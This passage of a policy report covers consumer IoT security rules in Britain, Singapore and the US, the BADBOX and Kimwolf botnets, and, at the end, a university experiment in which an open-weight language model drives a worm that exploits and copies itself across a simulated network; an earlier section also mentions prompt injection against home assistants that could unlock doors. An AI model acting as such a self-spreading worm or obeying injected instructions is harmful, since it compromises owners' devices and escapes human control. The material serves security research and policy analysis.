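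These fines could affect a large brand's finances, but they may matter much less to a small overseas seller with no British office or assets, because the regulator would struggle to collect them.

### Whether makers comply

DSIT commissioned a survey of manufacturers in the months before the duties took effect. Only 33 of the 394 manufacturers the researchers identified took part, and some of the others feared revealing that they did not comply. Among those that took part, 52% had met the password rule for all their products, 58% had a public contact for security reports and 27% stated a support period. At least 85% expected to meet each requirement by the deadline.

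The researchers also looked for public evidence on 70 companies. They found signs of at least partial compliance with the password rule at 46% of them, close to the survey figure, and a proper reporting contact at only about a third. For almost half, they couldn't tell whether the company had published a support period, although the rule is meant to ensure that an ordinary shopper can find it.

In its first year of enforcing the Act, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS, 2025) assessed 82 devices, including children's products, and found that 75% of those covered by the law failed to comply in some respect. It also checked the reporting policies of 152 manufacturers and had to advise more than half of them about the requirements. OPSS did not present the 82 devices as a random sample, and "non-compliance" could range from a shared password to a missing date. Even so, the 25%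 that complied fully is far below the 85% who had expected to be ready.

Each year, Panesar and colleagues check whether makers comply with part of the British law by looking for both a reporting policy and a timetable for replies. In 2025, 27.7% of the 491 makers in their worldwide sample passed, up from about 21% in 2024, which was more than double the 2023 figure. Some makers' new policies refer to the British Act by name, so the law probably caused part of the rise.

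The best-selling products do better. Panesar and colleagues checked whether the makers of the most popular connected products at large retailers gave people a way to report flaws.

| Retailers in | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| Other European countries | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| United States | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

The British rise is more reliable than the larger one in the United States, which has no national law on the matter, though the British numbers are small. The researchers changed their method between the two years and capped each retailer's list at 15 makers. This hardly changed the length of the British lists, but at Walmart they had checked 29 makers in 2024, including more obscure brands. Some of the American rise may also be due to the British law, since a maker that writes a reporting policy for Britain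 can publish it everywhere at no extra cost.

Within Britain, the type of shop made a large difference. At Currys, John Lewis and Argos, all 15 makers checked at each shop had a reporting channel, compared with nine of 15 at Amazon UK. A high-street chain chooses its stock and is liable as a distributor, but a marketplace that only lists other companies' goods may not be liable. DSIT found that 88% of the brands it mapped were on sale through third-party marketplaces. New makers also did poorly. Only 16 of the 68 that Panesar and colleagues added in 2025 had a reporting policy. At Walmart, the team found a vehicle tracker with no brand name, which leaves a researcher with nobody to contact.

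A reporting policy is an indirect sign of security. Its absence is a bad sign, but a company can have one and still make insecure devices. The cookware brand Tefal printed the address of its policy in its manuals, but by 2025 the link led to an error page. Makers of business equipment do much better on this measure, with 44 of 48 having a policy. Yet *Call for views on enterprise connected device security* (2025) reports that NCC Group, a security company commissioned by the government, found a wide range of serious vulnerabilities in some commonly used business devices. Neither OPSS nor Panesar and colleagues count hijacked devices, which would be more direct evidence.

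### Enforcement so far

OPSS has mostly advised companies. In the year to March 2026, it completed more than 100 further product assessments and checked more than 200 reporting policies. It described part of this work as "building evidence for future enforcement". It gave no new failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate has fallen from 75%.

OPSS's lists of enforcement actions for April to September 2025 and the following six months include none under the connected-products law. OPSS acted much faster in other fields. After inspecting 28 makers of heat-treated safety glass, it served nine notices prohibiting the sale of non-compliant products.

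There are reasons to be patient with a new law. Makers told DSIT that they were unsure which products it covered, such as devices that connect only through Bluetooth. They also worried about having to scrap existing stock, because the rules apply to every product on sale after the deadline. But a maker that has saved money by ignoring the rules for two years has not yet been fined. The threat of a £10 million fine will deter fewer companies if they never see OPSS impose one. The government does not have to publish its first official review until April 2029.

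### Three guidelines out of thirteen

The ten guidelines that did not become law ask makers to:

- store passwords and keys safely
- encrypt communications
- close connections that the device does not need
- check that nobody has tampered with the software
- protect personal data
- keep the device working through power and network failures
- monitor usage data for signs of attack
- let owners delete their data easily
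- make installation and maintenance simple
- check incoming data before using it

Part of the third guideline is missing as well, because the code asked for updates and the law asks only for a date.

The government wanted a baseline that would bring most of the benefit quickly without overburdening makers. The three chosen duties apply to almost any device, and an official can check them without seeing the source code. A duty to close unneeded connections would be harder to enforce, because someone would have to decide which connections each product needs. Makers told DSIT that the requirements were generally straightforward, except for the support period, and they liked the idea of phasing them in. Ministers can add duties by regulation, without a new Act. By December 2025 they had added none, although they had amended the rules to recognise security labels from Japan and Singapore.

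Some industry experts called the bill's scope "basic" when it appeared, ITPro reported in *Practicality of UK government's cyber bill criticised by industry experts*. They have a good technical case. DSIT cites the security company Kaspersky's finding that attackers mostly take over connected devices by cracking weak passwords or exploiting flaws in network services. The law deals directly with passwords, but for software flaws it only ensures that researchers can report them and that buyers can find out when updates will end. The Mirai variant of November 2016 could therefore have spread among devices that met all three requirements.

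A longer list of rules would not necessarily have made devices safer, though. Three-quarters of the products OPSS checked failed rules their own industry considers easy. With makers still certifying themselves and nobody yet fined, adding ten harder rules would probably have left the products on sale even further from meeting the law. The most useful additions would be a duty to fix serious flaws and a minimum support period, which would address the damage to strangers that the present duties do not cover. Both would cost makers far more than publishing a web page, and would need a regulator willing to test products and stop sales.

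### The same route for AI

Britain is now taking the same first steps with AI. On 31 January 2025, DSIT published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI, again with 13 principles, which cover an AI system from design to disposal. Developers should, among other things, assess threats, secure their suppliers, test before release, provide security updates and monitor how the system behaves. DSIT intended the code from the start as the basis for an international standard. ETSI published a technical specification based on it, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and announced a full European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. Both the code and the standard remain voluntary in Britain.

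The code covers AI systems in general, including those that use language models, so it covers a voice assistant that books repairs. A washing machine brand that builds another company's model into its product would have responsibilities of its own. Two provisions matter particularly for agentic features. Developers should give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its task, and should design it so that people can oversee it. The code has no separate rules for household products, so a maker has to decide for itself whether an assistant that can order detergent should also be able to unlock the front door, and whether it should ask first.

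The existing Act covers some of the same products. Its reporting and support duties extend to software used in connection with a product's intended purpose, even if that software runs on the maker's servers, so they probably cover the assistant behind a smart speaker. Someone who discovered how to trick the assistant into opening a lock should at least find a contact to report the flaw to. But none of the three duties limits what the assistant may do or requires the maker to test how it handles hostile instructions.

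About six years passed between the voluntary code for connected devices and the first legal duties based on it. At the same pace, duties based on the AI code would take effect in early 2031, but Amazon has been selling an assistant with agentic features since 2025.

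## Security labels in Singapore and the United States

A security label is a mark on a product's box or web page showing that the product meets a published security standard. It mainly addresses the problem that sellers know more than shoppers about how secure a product is. Unlike Britain's ban on shared default passwords, a voluntary label leaves insecure products on sale and relies on shoppers to avoid them. Singapore has issued a national label since 2020. The United States announced its own in July 2023, but no product carries it yet.

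### What shoppers can find out without a label

In September and October 2024, FTC staff tried to find out how long 184 connected products would receive software updates. According to the FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), they chose products by different makers in 64 categories, from light bulbs to hearing aids. For each one, they spent up to three minutes on the maker's product page and up to three more on Google. They did not open linked manuals or warranties. Most shoppers spend less time looking, since people spend less than a minute on the average web page.

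| Where staff looked | Found a support period or end date | Found none |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's product page | 21 (11.4%) | 163 (88.6%) |
| Google | 60 (32.6%) | 124 (67.4%) |
| Both together | 64 (34.8%) | 120 (65.2%) |

A Google search found the support period for 43 products whose own pages lacked it, in 30 cases elsewhere on the maker's website. The makers of those 30 products had already announced the support period and could have repeated it on the product page at almost no cost. For the other 120 products, the maker may never have decided how long to provide support.

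Some of the published information was unreliable. Two product pages promised "lifetime" support, but staff read elsewhere on the makers' websites that support for one product would end in 2028 and that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. For another product, Google's AI-written summary gave the battery life, three to six months, as the support period.

The market as a whole is probably worse than these figures suggest, because staff took many of the products from PCMag's and Consumer Reports' lists of tested devices, which tend to leave out obscure brands.

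A security label could show the support period in the same place and the same words on every product, and someone other than the maker could verify that period. But a label helps buyers choose only if some products fail to earn it. Higginbotham (2026), in *Some smart home companies still lag on security basics*, reports that 84% of 80 smart home makers already give security researchers an easy-to-find contact. A label for that alone would appear on most well-known brands and give shoppers little useful information.

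### Singapore's four levels

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme grades products from one to four asterisks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025) specifies what each level requires. Many of these requirements come from EN 303 645, the European standard that grew out of Britain's voluntary code.

| Level | What the product must meet | How the laboratory checks |
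|---|---|---|
| 1 | No shared default passwords, a way to report flaws, and software updates | Reviews the maker's declaration and evidence |
| 2 | All the mandatory requirements of EN 303 645 | Reviews the maker's declaration and evidence |
| 3 | Level 2, plus secure development practices | Also scans the software |
| 4 | Level 3, plus resistance to common attacks | Also tries to break in |

At the first two levels, the maker fills in a declaration and supports it with descriptions, screenshots or process charts. The laboratory assesses these documents but does not test the product. The agency reviews them again before it awards the label.

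At Level 3, the maker hands over the device's built-in software and its phone app, with a list of the third-party components in them. The laboratory runs automated tools that look for malware, common programming errors and components with known flaws. The tools raise many false alarms, so the laboratory and the maker go through the results together. The maker then repairs the real faults, and the laboratory scans the software again. Scanning and reporting take about three to five working days. The agency expects a Level 3 product to withstand unskilled attackers who use ready-made tools.

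Level 4 adds a penetration test, in which the laboratory attacks the device as an outsider would. Even passing this test shows only "a basic level of resistance", according to the agency's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers*.

The hidden login on XiongMai's recorders shows how much the type of check matters. It would have broken the Level 1 rule, but a brand unaware of it could have signed the declaration honestly, and a laboratory reading screenshots of the settings page would probably have missed it. The Level 3 scan can detect passwords written into the software. For a device built from another company's circuit board, one or two asterisks therefore mean only that the brand has made a plausible case on paper.

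If a labelled product turns out not to meet its declaration, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore asks the maker to correct it, and may review or remove the label.

### Why routers had to join

The scheme is voluntary except for Wi-Fi routers, which must meet at least Level 1 under Singapore's telecommunications law to be sold for local use. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026) explains that routers are singled out because an attacker who controls one can try to reach the other devices in the home and can also use the router in a botnet. In 2025, Singapore took part in an international operation against a botnet of hundreds of thousands of devices, more than 2,700 of them in Singapore.

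The second reason concerns damage to strangers, which a voluntary label does little to prevent. Singapore made the label compulsory for routers, so households no longer decide whether to buy a labelled one. For routers, the label therefore works more like the British Act than like a guide for shoppers.

The government plans to raise the minimum for routers to Level 2 by the end of 2027. It considers Level 1 too weak against attackers who exploit poor encryption, login systems or data storage. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Outlines Wholistic Plan to Strengthen Cybersecurity Framework*, the agency is also exploring a Level 2 requirement for internet-connected cameras. Makers would still declare their own compliance under both changes. The ministry did not say how many of the 2,700 infected devices carried a label, a figure that would have helped show whether Level 1 works.

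### How many products carry the label, and where it counts

By mid-February 2026, 870 products had earned a Singapore label. Fewer have a valid one, because labels expire. Those on the current list last three years, and the agency moves expired labels to an archive. Its *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* product list had 516 entries in early 2026.

At first, most makers did only the minimum. The Atlantic Council (2022), an American think tank, counted 176 labels in July 2022, of which 148 were at Level 1, 16 at Level 2 and ten at Level 4. Many of the labelled products were routers, for which Level 1 was mandatory. Even so, few makers had seen a reason to go further, although the Atlantic Council regarded the incentive to reach higher levels as one of the main advantages of a graded label.

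Singapore has also persuaded other countries to recognise its label, so that makers do not pay for the same assessment twice. Japan became the fifth country to do so, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026).

| Country | What its scheme counts for in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Finland | One application could earn both countries' labels at Levels 3 and 4, but Finland ended its label in July 2025 |
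| Germany | The German label meets the Level 2 requirements |
| South Korea | The basic Korean certificate meets the Level 3 requirements |
| Britain | Compliance with the British Act allows a simpler application for Level 1 |
| Japan | A Japanese label allows a simpler application from June 2026 |

Other countries vary in how far they recognise Singapore's label. Britain treats any product with the label as complying with its Act, as the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition* (2025) explains. But Japan accepts the label as meeting only part of the requirements for its lowest grade, according to *Regarding Mutual Recognition Application for Singapore CLS & JC-STAR*, from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency.

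These agreements save makers money, which may matter a good deal to a firm selling in several small markets. But each country then depends on the others' checks. British makers certify their own compliance, and OPSS found that most of the covered products it assessed fell short. Singapore still requires an application from British makers, but it would be risky to shorten that application much by relying on a British statement of compliance.

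### The slow start of the US Cyber Trust Mark

The American label is simpler for shoppers. In a discussion paper, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, favoured a single "seal of approval" with more detail available online (NIST, 2021). The Cyber Trust Mark follows that pattern, so a product either has the mark or does not. Shoppers can scan a code on the box to see how long the maker will provide security updates and how to set up the device safely.

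If a label has only a single mark, a maker that has passed gains nothing by exceeding the requirements. If the label is graded, shoppers may read one asterisk out of four as a poor result and choose an unlabelled rival that may be worse.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the programme in March 2024 for wireless household products. The FCC made it voluntary, reasoning that it needed the industry's cooperation. A maker has an approved laboratory test the product, then applies to a label administrator, a private body that the FCC authorises to grant the mark. One of these bodies, the lead administrator, also recommends security standards and tests to the FCC.

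In December 2024, the FCC gave this job to UL Solutions, an American product-testing company. Six months later the programme stopped. FCC officials were concerned that UL was part of a joint venture with a Chinese firm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators*, and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, was looking into the company's connections to China. Friedman (2025) reported in *Consumer tech group anticipates next steps in IoT cyber labeling program* that the review was nearing its end by mid-November 2025. UL nevertheless withdrew on 19 December, according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 15-Business Day Filing Window* (2026).

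On 13 April 2026, about ten months after the programme stopped, the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies the security of connected devices, to replace UL as lead administrator. The FCC had some reason for caution, because the lead administrator helps decide which tests every product must pass. But the change of administrator explains only part of the delay. UL had submitted a first set of recommendations before it left, and FCC staff were still reviewing them in April, according to *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (FCC, 2026).

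On 27 October 2026, the FCC asked for comments on how the label should work. A Nextgov report, *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), describes the main proposals. Makers would have to renew each product's certification every three years and show that it met any requirements added in the meantime. Baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products might face more frequent checks while on sale, because hacking them could do more harm. The FCC is also considering how to discourage counterfeit labels and whether the code on the box should lead to a government web address. Comments are due by 23 December.

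A committee of interested parties had recommended renewal every five years, to spare makers the expense. FCC staff replied that threats change too fast for that. Both periods are long compared with how quickly software flaws appear, as the OpenSSL example showed, so under either proposal a camera could pass its test in January and have a serious flaw by spring. Checks on products already on sale would address this better than a shorter renewal period, if the FCC does them often enough.

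### Why no American product has the mark yet

Several steps remain before administrators can accept applications from makers. The FCC first has to adopt the standards and tests and set up a way to accredit administrators. Each administrator must then obtain accreditation and sign an agreement on the use of the mark. In August 2026, the FCC conditionally approved two more administrators, but a conditionally approved body may not yet authorise the label (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators*, 2026). An administrator would also lose its authority if it became affiliated with a producer of equipment on the Covered List, the FCC's list of equipment judged a national security risk.

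Olivia Trusty, the FCC commissioner in charge of the programme, said in October 2026 that she hoped labelled products would reach shoppers within a year. In *U.S. Cyber Trust Mark*, Collins (2026) gives the FCC's forecast as late 2027, more than four years after the programme's announcement.

Some makers may then decide not to apply. In *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, the law firm Wiley warns its clients to weigh the label's commercial value against the legal risk of vouching for a product's security. The FCC declined to protect participants from lawsuits under state law, and the mark could also expose them to deception cases like the FTC's against TRENDnet and D-Link. This risk makes the mark more believable, since a maker with a weak product would be foolish to apply, but it may also keep out some careful makers.

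### Whether shoppers would pay for a label

A voluntary label works only if enough people choose labelled products. In Collins's interview, Grace Burkard, ioXt's director of operations, said Americans are willing to pay more for more secure devices, though she has an interest in persuading makers to join. Academic researchers, including Johnson, Blythe and colleagues in 2020 and Emami-Naeini and colleagues, have studied how labels affect what people choose and what they say they would pay.

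Researchers commonly use choice experiments to estimate how much extra people would pay for a security label. A participant might choose between two otherwise identical cameras, one at $40 without the label and one at $46 with it. Researchers can then calculate the label's value from many such choices at different prices. This method separates the effect of the label from that of the brand or picture quality, which is difficult to do with sales figures.

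The result probably overstates what people would spend in a shop. In many of these experiments, participants do not pay for the product they pick. They also see the label, often with an explanation, whereas a shopper using a phone to compare thirty cameras may never notice it.

In the invented example of the two camera makers, the careful maker's profit depends on how many buyers notice the label. If the label informs all 100,000 buyers, the maker can raise its margin from $2 to $10 and earn $1 million, or $700,000 after paying $300,000 for updates. If only a quarter notice the label and the rest buy the cheaper camera, the maker sells 25,000 cameras and earns $250,000, which is $50,000 less than the updates cost. A choice experiment could produce the same answers in both cases.

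Vetrivel found that sales were linked to better security ratings or fuller information about updates. This is the closest evidence from real purchases, and it suggests that the willingness to pay is not purely hypothetical, but it does not concern government labels.

If shoppers in Singapore paid noticeably more for each extra asterisk on the label, makers should move up the levels without pressure from the government. Few had done so by 2022. On 12 February 2026, ASUS obtained Level 2 labels for nine routers. It may have expected the higher grade to attract customers, or it may have been preparing for the stricter rule on routers that the government announced less than three weeks later.

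One of Singapore's officials told Cybersecurity Magazine that they track the number of labelled products, moves to higher levels and public awareness of the label. None of these figures measures whether the label changed what anybody bought. An online shop could find out fairly cheaply by showing the label to a random half of its visitors and comparing what the two halves bought. A large difference would support voluntary labels, while almost no difference would strengthen the case for compulsory rules and make Singapore's treatment of routers the better model.

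### Labels and devices that act

Neither scheme has a criterion for features that let a device act on its own. Singapore's four levels, as the agency describes them, cover things like passwords, updates, secure development and resistance to hacking. None of them limits what a product may do on its owner's behalf or requires it to ask first. A speaker that can spend money could earn four asterisks by meeting the same requirements as one that only plays music.

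The FCC has not adopted its standards, so it could still add such a criterion. But *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (Geller, 2026) does not list AI among the subjects on which the agency is seeking comment, which include the label's design, renewal, complaints and checks after sale.

The American programme suits these products better in one respect, because laboratories will test the phone app and the maker's online services as well as the device. If a company runs its own assistant for its own speaker, the test probably covers the assistant. But the rules exclude outside components that the maker does not control, so a washing machine that accepts commands from another company's assistant could earn the mark without anyone testing how the assistant behaves.

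Even with a criterion in place, certification would be difficult because a device's behaviour can change after the test. A maker applying for Singapore's Level 3 supplies a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for each software file. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash, so an inspector can later confirm that a device is running the software the laboratory scanned. But the language model behind an assistant usually runs on a company's servers, and the company can replace it without changing any file on the device. The hashes would still match and a three-year label would remain valid, although the product might respond differently to the same request.

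A laboratory could repeat its tests after every update, but if the company updated the model once a month, that would take 36 rounds during the three-year life of one label. One inspection can show whether a device has a shared default password, and the result applies to every unit with the same software. Each round of tests on an assistant would be less conclusive, because an assistant can receive an unlimited variety of requests and may not answer the same request in the same way twice.

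Suppose a laboratory asks an assistant 1,000 times to do something it should refuse, such as unlocking the front door for a stranger, and it refuses every time. The laboratory can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%, using the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number of tests. If a million homes each received one such request, up to about 3,000 doors could be unlocked at that rate. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble those in real homes, but attackers look for unusual requests that work. They may also use prompt injection, which means hiding an instruction in material that the assistant reads.

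A label could more easily cover fixed limits that the model cannot override. For example, a door lock's software could keep the door locked until the owner types a code, whatever command the assistant sends. A laboratory could scan and test that software in the usual way, and replacing the model would not affect the result. This approach suits a few dangerous actions, such as unlocking doors, turning on ovens or spending above a set amount. It does not help with mistakes of judgement within those limits, such as booking an unsuitable repairer. To catch those, inspectors would have to keep testing the assistant that customers are using, much as the FCC is considering for baby monitors and cameras.

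## Unbranded Android TV boxes, 2022 to 2026

An Android TV box is a small computer that plugs into a television and plays video from the internet. Established electronics companies sell some of these boxes, but many others have an obscure brand or none. The makers of those boxes have little reason to apply for a security label. Mirai's operators had to break into cameras and recorders after they were sold, whereas many unbranded boxes come with malware already installed. An infected box can make money for the malware's operators while it is plugged in.

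### How a box earns money after the sale

KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes boxes priced from $40 to $400 and sold under many brands and model numbers. Third-party sellers list them on Amazon, Best Buy, Newegg and Walmart, often promising free subscription television. Superbox, a popular brand, says it sells only hardware. But TechNadu's *Streaming Devices and IoT Security Threats* points out that owners can get the free programmes only by replacing Google's official app store with an unofficial one.

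The low prices have partly ordinary reasons. The boxes run the Android Open Source Project, the free version of Google's operating system, which any manufacturer can copy. Google tests the devices it certifies, but these boxes are uncertified, so it has no record of how secure they are. A maker that skips certification and updates saves the cost of both. Those savings cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the maker of a box that sells for $400 could easily afford a few dollars' worth of updates.

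The other reason is income after the sale. HUMAN Security, a company that detects online fraud, has investigated an operation it calls BADBOX 2.0, which controlled more than a million cheap devices. Abel, Agnese and colleagues (2025), in *Satori Threat Intelligence Disruption*, explain how the criminals made advertisers pay for views and clicks that did not come from people. Infected boxes loaded advertisements that nobody could see, some of them in hidden browser windows that opened the criminals' own game websites. The investigators found nearly 1,000 of these websites. Other boxes clicked on advertisements by themselves.

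The criminals also rented out the owners' internet connections as residential proxies. These services route customers' traffic through other people's homes, so that it appears to come from there. A ticket seller's website may block a thousand purchases from one data centre, but it will probably accept one from each of a thousand homes. Some customers use proxies to take over accounts or commit advertising fraud, and others to copy websites in bulk. According to KrebsOnSecurity, experts linked some of the copying in 2025 to AI projects, which need a lot of data, so some of the demand for hijacked boxes may come from the AI industry.

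This income lets sellers who install proxy software undercut those who don't, as an example with invented figures shows. A box costs $38 to make and sells for $40. A proxy service pays 50 cents a month for access to it, or $12 over two years. A seller that installs the proxy software earns $14 per box, and an honest seller earns $2. The first seller can cut its price to $30 and still make $4, but the honest seller would lose $8 at that price. The careful camera maker in the earlier example was at a disadvantage because security cost money, and the honest seller here also gives up the proxy income.

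We don't know how much of the money reaches the companies that assemble the boxes. Abel and colleagues identified four criminal groups, which shared servers and had business ties. One of them developed the malware and coordinated which versions went on which devices. That required access to the supply chain, but a manufacturer may have cooperated, or a software supplier may have deceived it. At least one brand was involved, since Abel and colleagues traced one of the hidden advertising schemes to apps developed by LongTV, a Malaysian company's brand of television devices.

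### BADBOX and its successor

Renting out home connections was an established business before BADBOX. A service called 911S5 did so from 2014 until 2022, and was popular on criminal forums. It closed a week after KrebsOnSecurity published an investigation into its origins. The service said a hacker had destroyed its customer records. The US government later imposed sanctions on its alleged creators, but by then other services had taken over its customers.

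HUMAN Security discovered the first BADBOX operation in 2023. It found signs of infection on more than 74,000 Android phones, tablets and TV boxes sold through normal retail channels. Some infected devices were on American public school networks.

After the discovery, the criminals' servers went offline and major marketplaces removed the infected models. The criminals edited the model names out of product pictures and listed the devices again, though investigators soon noticed. In December 2024, the German government cut off part of the remaining network. But by January 2025, the criminals had built BADBOX 2.0, which was more than ten times as large and had infected projectors, tablets and car entertainment systems as well as TV boxes. All the devices came from mainland China. More than a third of those HUMAN observed were in Brazil, where these cheap boxes are especially popular.

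Some devices came from the factory with the malware installed, and others downloaded it when their owners first switched them on. The rest were infected when their owners installed one of more than 200 infected apps from unofficial app stores. Many of these were copies of popular apps. They worked as advertised, so an owner who installed one to show a phone's screen on the television would see it work and suspect nothing.

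The FBI publicly warned about BADBOX 2.0 in June 2025, and Google sued 25 unidentified people over it a month later. Both gave much higher figures for its size than HUMAN did.

| Date | Source of the figure | Devices infected |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | HUMAN, for the first BADBOX | More than 74,000 |
| January 2025 | HUMAN, for BADBOX 2.0 | More than 1 million |
| June 2025 | FBI, for BADBOX 2.0 | Millions |
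| July 2025 | Google, for BADBOX 2.0 | More than 10 million |

The botnet probably did not grow tenfold in six months. HUMAN could count only devices whose traffic it observed, and Google may have used a broader definition or been able to observe more devices. Both counts show that closing down the first operation did not stop the business for long.

Google could act against some parts of this business but not others. It closed the advertising accounts that collected money from BADBOX 2.0, which probably hurt the criminals, but rent from proxy customers does not pass through Google. Its malware scanner, Play Protect, blocks the infected apps on certified Android devices, but the infected boxes are not certified. The FBI told households to avoid unofficial app stores, watch their network traffic and keep their devices' software up to date. But most people don't know how to inspect their network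 traffic, and they can't install updates that the maker never issues.

### How Kimwolf reached boxes behind the router

A home router normally blocks connections that start outside the home. Mirai spread among devices reachable from the public internet, so a TV box behind a router would usually have been safe from it. In October 2025, a botnet called Kimwolf began infecting such boxes in large numbers. Its operators used residential proxies to get past the routers.

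Proxy customers should be able to use a household's connection only to visit the public internet. Benjamin Brundage, founder of the security company Synthient, found that some proxy services also let customers reach other devices in the home. Many TV boxes had no defence against this. Brundage bought several of the models most common in the botnet and found that virtually all had left the factory with a testing mode switched on. In this mode, a box accepts commands from any device on the home network without a password.

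Kimwolf could therefore infect a household's devices without anyone there doing anything unusual. KrebsOnSecurity gives the example of a guest whose phone contains an app with hidden proxy software. When the guest joins the Wi-Fi, the household's connection appears for rent on a proxy service. Kimwolf's operators use the connection to search the home network, where they find a TV box and a digital photo frame and infect both before the guest leaves.

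Photo frames were another common target. In November 2025, the security company Quokka reported serious flaws in frames that run an app called Uhale, including the model that was Amazon's best-selling digital frame in March 2025. So buying a popular product would not necessarily have protected a household.

By the end of December, Synthient was tracking about two million infected devices, concentrated in Vietnam, Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States. About two-thirds of them, roughly 1.3 million, were Android TV boxes. The Chinese security company XLab separately estimated 1.8 million or more infected devices. As with Mirai, the number of internet addresses was higher, at 2.7 million.

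Nearly all the new infections that Brundage saw came through IPIDEA, a Chinese company that was by most accounts the world's largest residential proxy service. It had advertised more than 100 million home connections in a single week. Other proxy companies resold its service under their own names, much as camera brands had sold XiongMai's circuit boards. Brundage warned 11 providers in mid-December. IPIDEA blamed an old testing module, which it said it had taken offline, and Brundage found that the fix worked. The company had earlier denied any link with Aisuru, the botnet from which Kimwolf developed. KrebsOnSecurity says that may have been true, but considers Brundage's data clear proof that Kimwolf was exploiting IPIDEA's network on a large scale.

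IPIDEA fixed the flaw within about two weeks of the warning, much faster than XiongMai had responded to warnings about its recorders. One difference is that IPIDEA could change its service centrally, on its own computers, whereas XiongMai's flaws were in devices in millions of homes. IPIDEA's fix closed the main route to the boxes but left the boxes as insecure as before.

### The attacks and the seizures

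Kimwolf's operators sold DDoS attacks as well as proxy connections. An attack in November 2025 reached 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the traffic that took down Krebs's website in 2016. Observers at first attributed some of Kimwolf's activity to Aisuru, which had appeared in late 2024 and was setting records by mid-2025.

On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized internet domains and servers belonging to the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. Canadian and German police acted against suspected operators the same day. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the four botnets had together infected more than three million devices, most of them video recorders, cameras, routers and other connected products. The operators rented the devices to other criminals, and some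 demanded money from victims to stop an attack. Individual victims reported losses of tens of thousands of dollars.

Court documents attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid, 25,000 to Kimwolf and 1,000 to Mossad. Kimwolf's total is low for a botnet of two million devices, even one only about five months old. Its operators may have earned more from renting out the devices' internet connections as proxies. Aisuru's operators had also moved toward renting out proxies in October 2025, and KrebsOnSecurity described this business as more lucrative and sustainable than attacks. A proxy can work unnoticed for years, without drawing the police attention that comes from knocking a large website offline.

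Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in Ottawa on 20 May 2026 on suspicion of building and operating Kimwolf. He faces criminal charges in Canada and the United States.

The operation took away the operators' control servers but did not repair the infected devices, which still had the testing mode switched on and had received no update. After an earlier takedown, Brundage had watched Kimwolf recover from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days. IPIDEA's fix should make that harder to repeat, but the method is now public. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported on the day of the seizures that several newer botnets had copied it and were competing for the same devices.

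Shops could have reduced the number of new victims by no longer selling the boxes, but TechNadu found that many of the devices named in legal actions by Google and others were still on sale. Amazon and Walmart had reputations to protect, but they also earned money from merchants who sold the boxes, and few customers would have blamed the shop for a problem they could not see.

Lindsay Kaye of HUMAN Security advises shoppers to buy from well-known brands. Some technically skilled owners object to throwing the boxes away, because they can replace the factory software with a clean version. But most buyers do not know that their box is infected or how to replace its software.

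### More known flaws, and no updates

AI is making it easier to find flaws in software. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, roughly the same share as before.

Because the total number of flaws has grown so much, a steady share still amounts to about 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than about 700 in 2025. A phone that receives updates is exposed to a newly discovered flaw for a few days or weeks, while a device without updates is exposed for as long as it is in use. Research that makes supported products safer can make unsupported ones more dangerous, because attackers read the same announcements as the companies that write the fixes.

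Using AI to find new flaws changes little for many TV boxes, because attackers can already give them commands without a password. It matters more for products that were reasonably secure when they left the factory but are no longer supported. An old router with no default password and no open testing mode may have escaped attack mainly because nobody had made the effort to study it, and AI reduces that effort.

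### Two experiments with self-copying AI

A worm is malware that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so it stops spreading once enough owners have repaired the flaws it uses. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues at the University of Toronto and elsewhere tested whether a worm could use a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. They built the worm around an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run. The model was small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that usually runs AI models.

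They released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers and connected devices, and left it alone for seven days each time. On average, it gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The worm also used public security notices to exploit three flaws that were disclosed after the model's training ended.

The connected devices on the network were too weak to run the model, so when the worm took over one of them, it relied on an infected machine with a GPU to run it. A camera could help the worm reach new targets, but it could not sustain the worm by itself.

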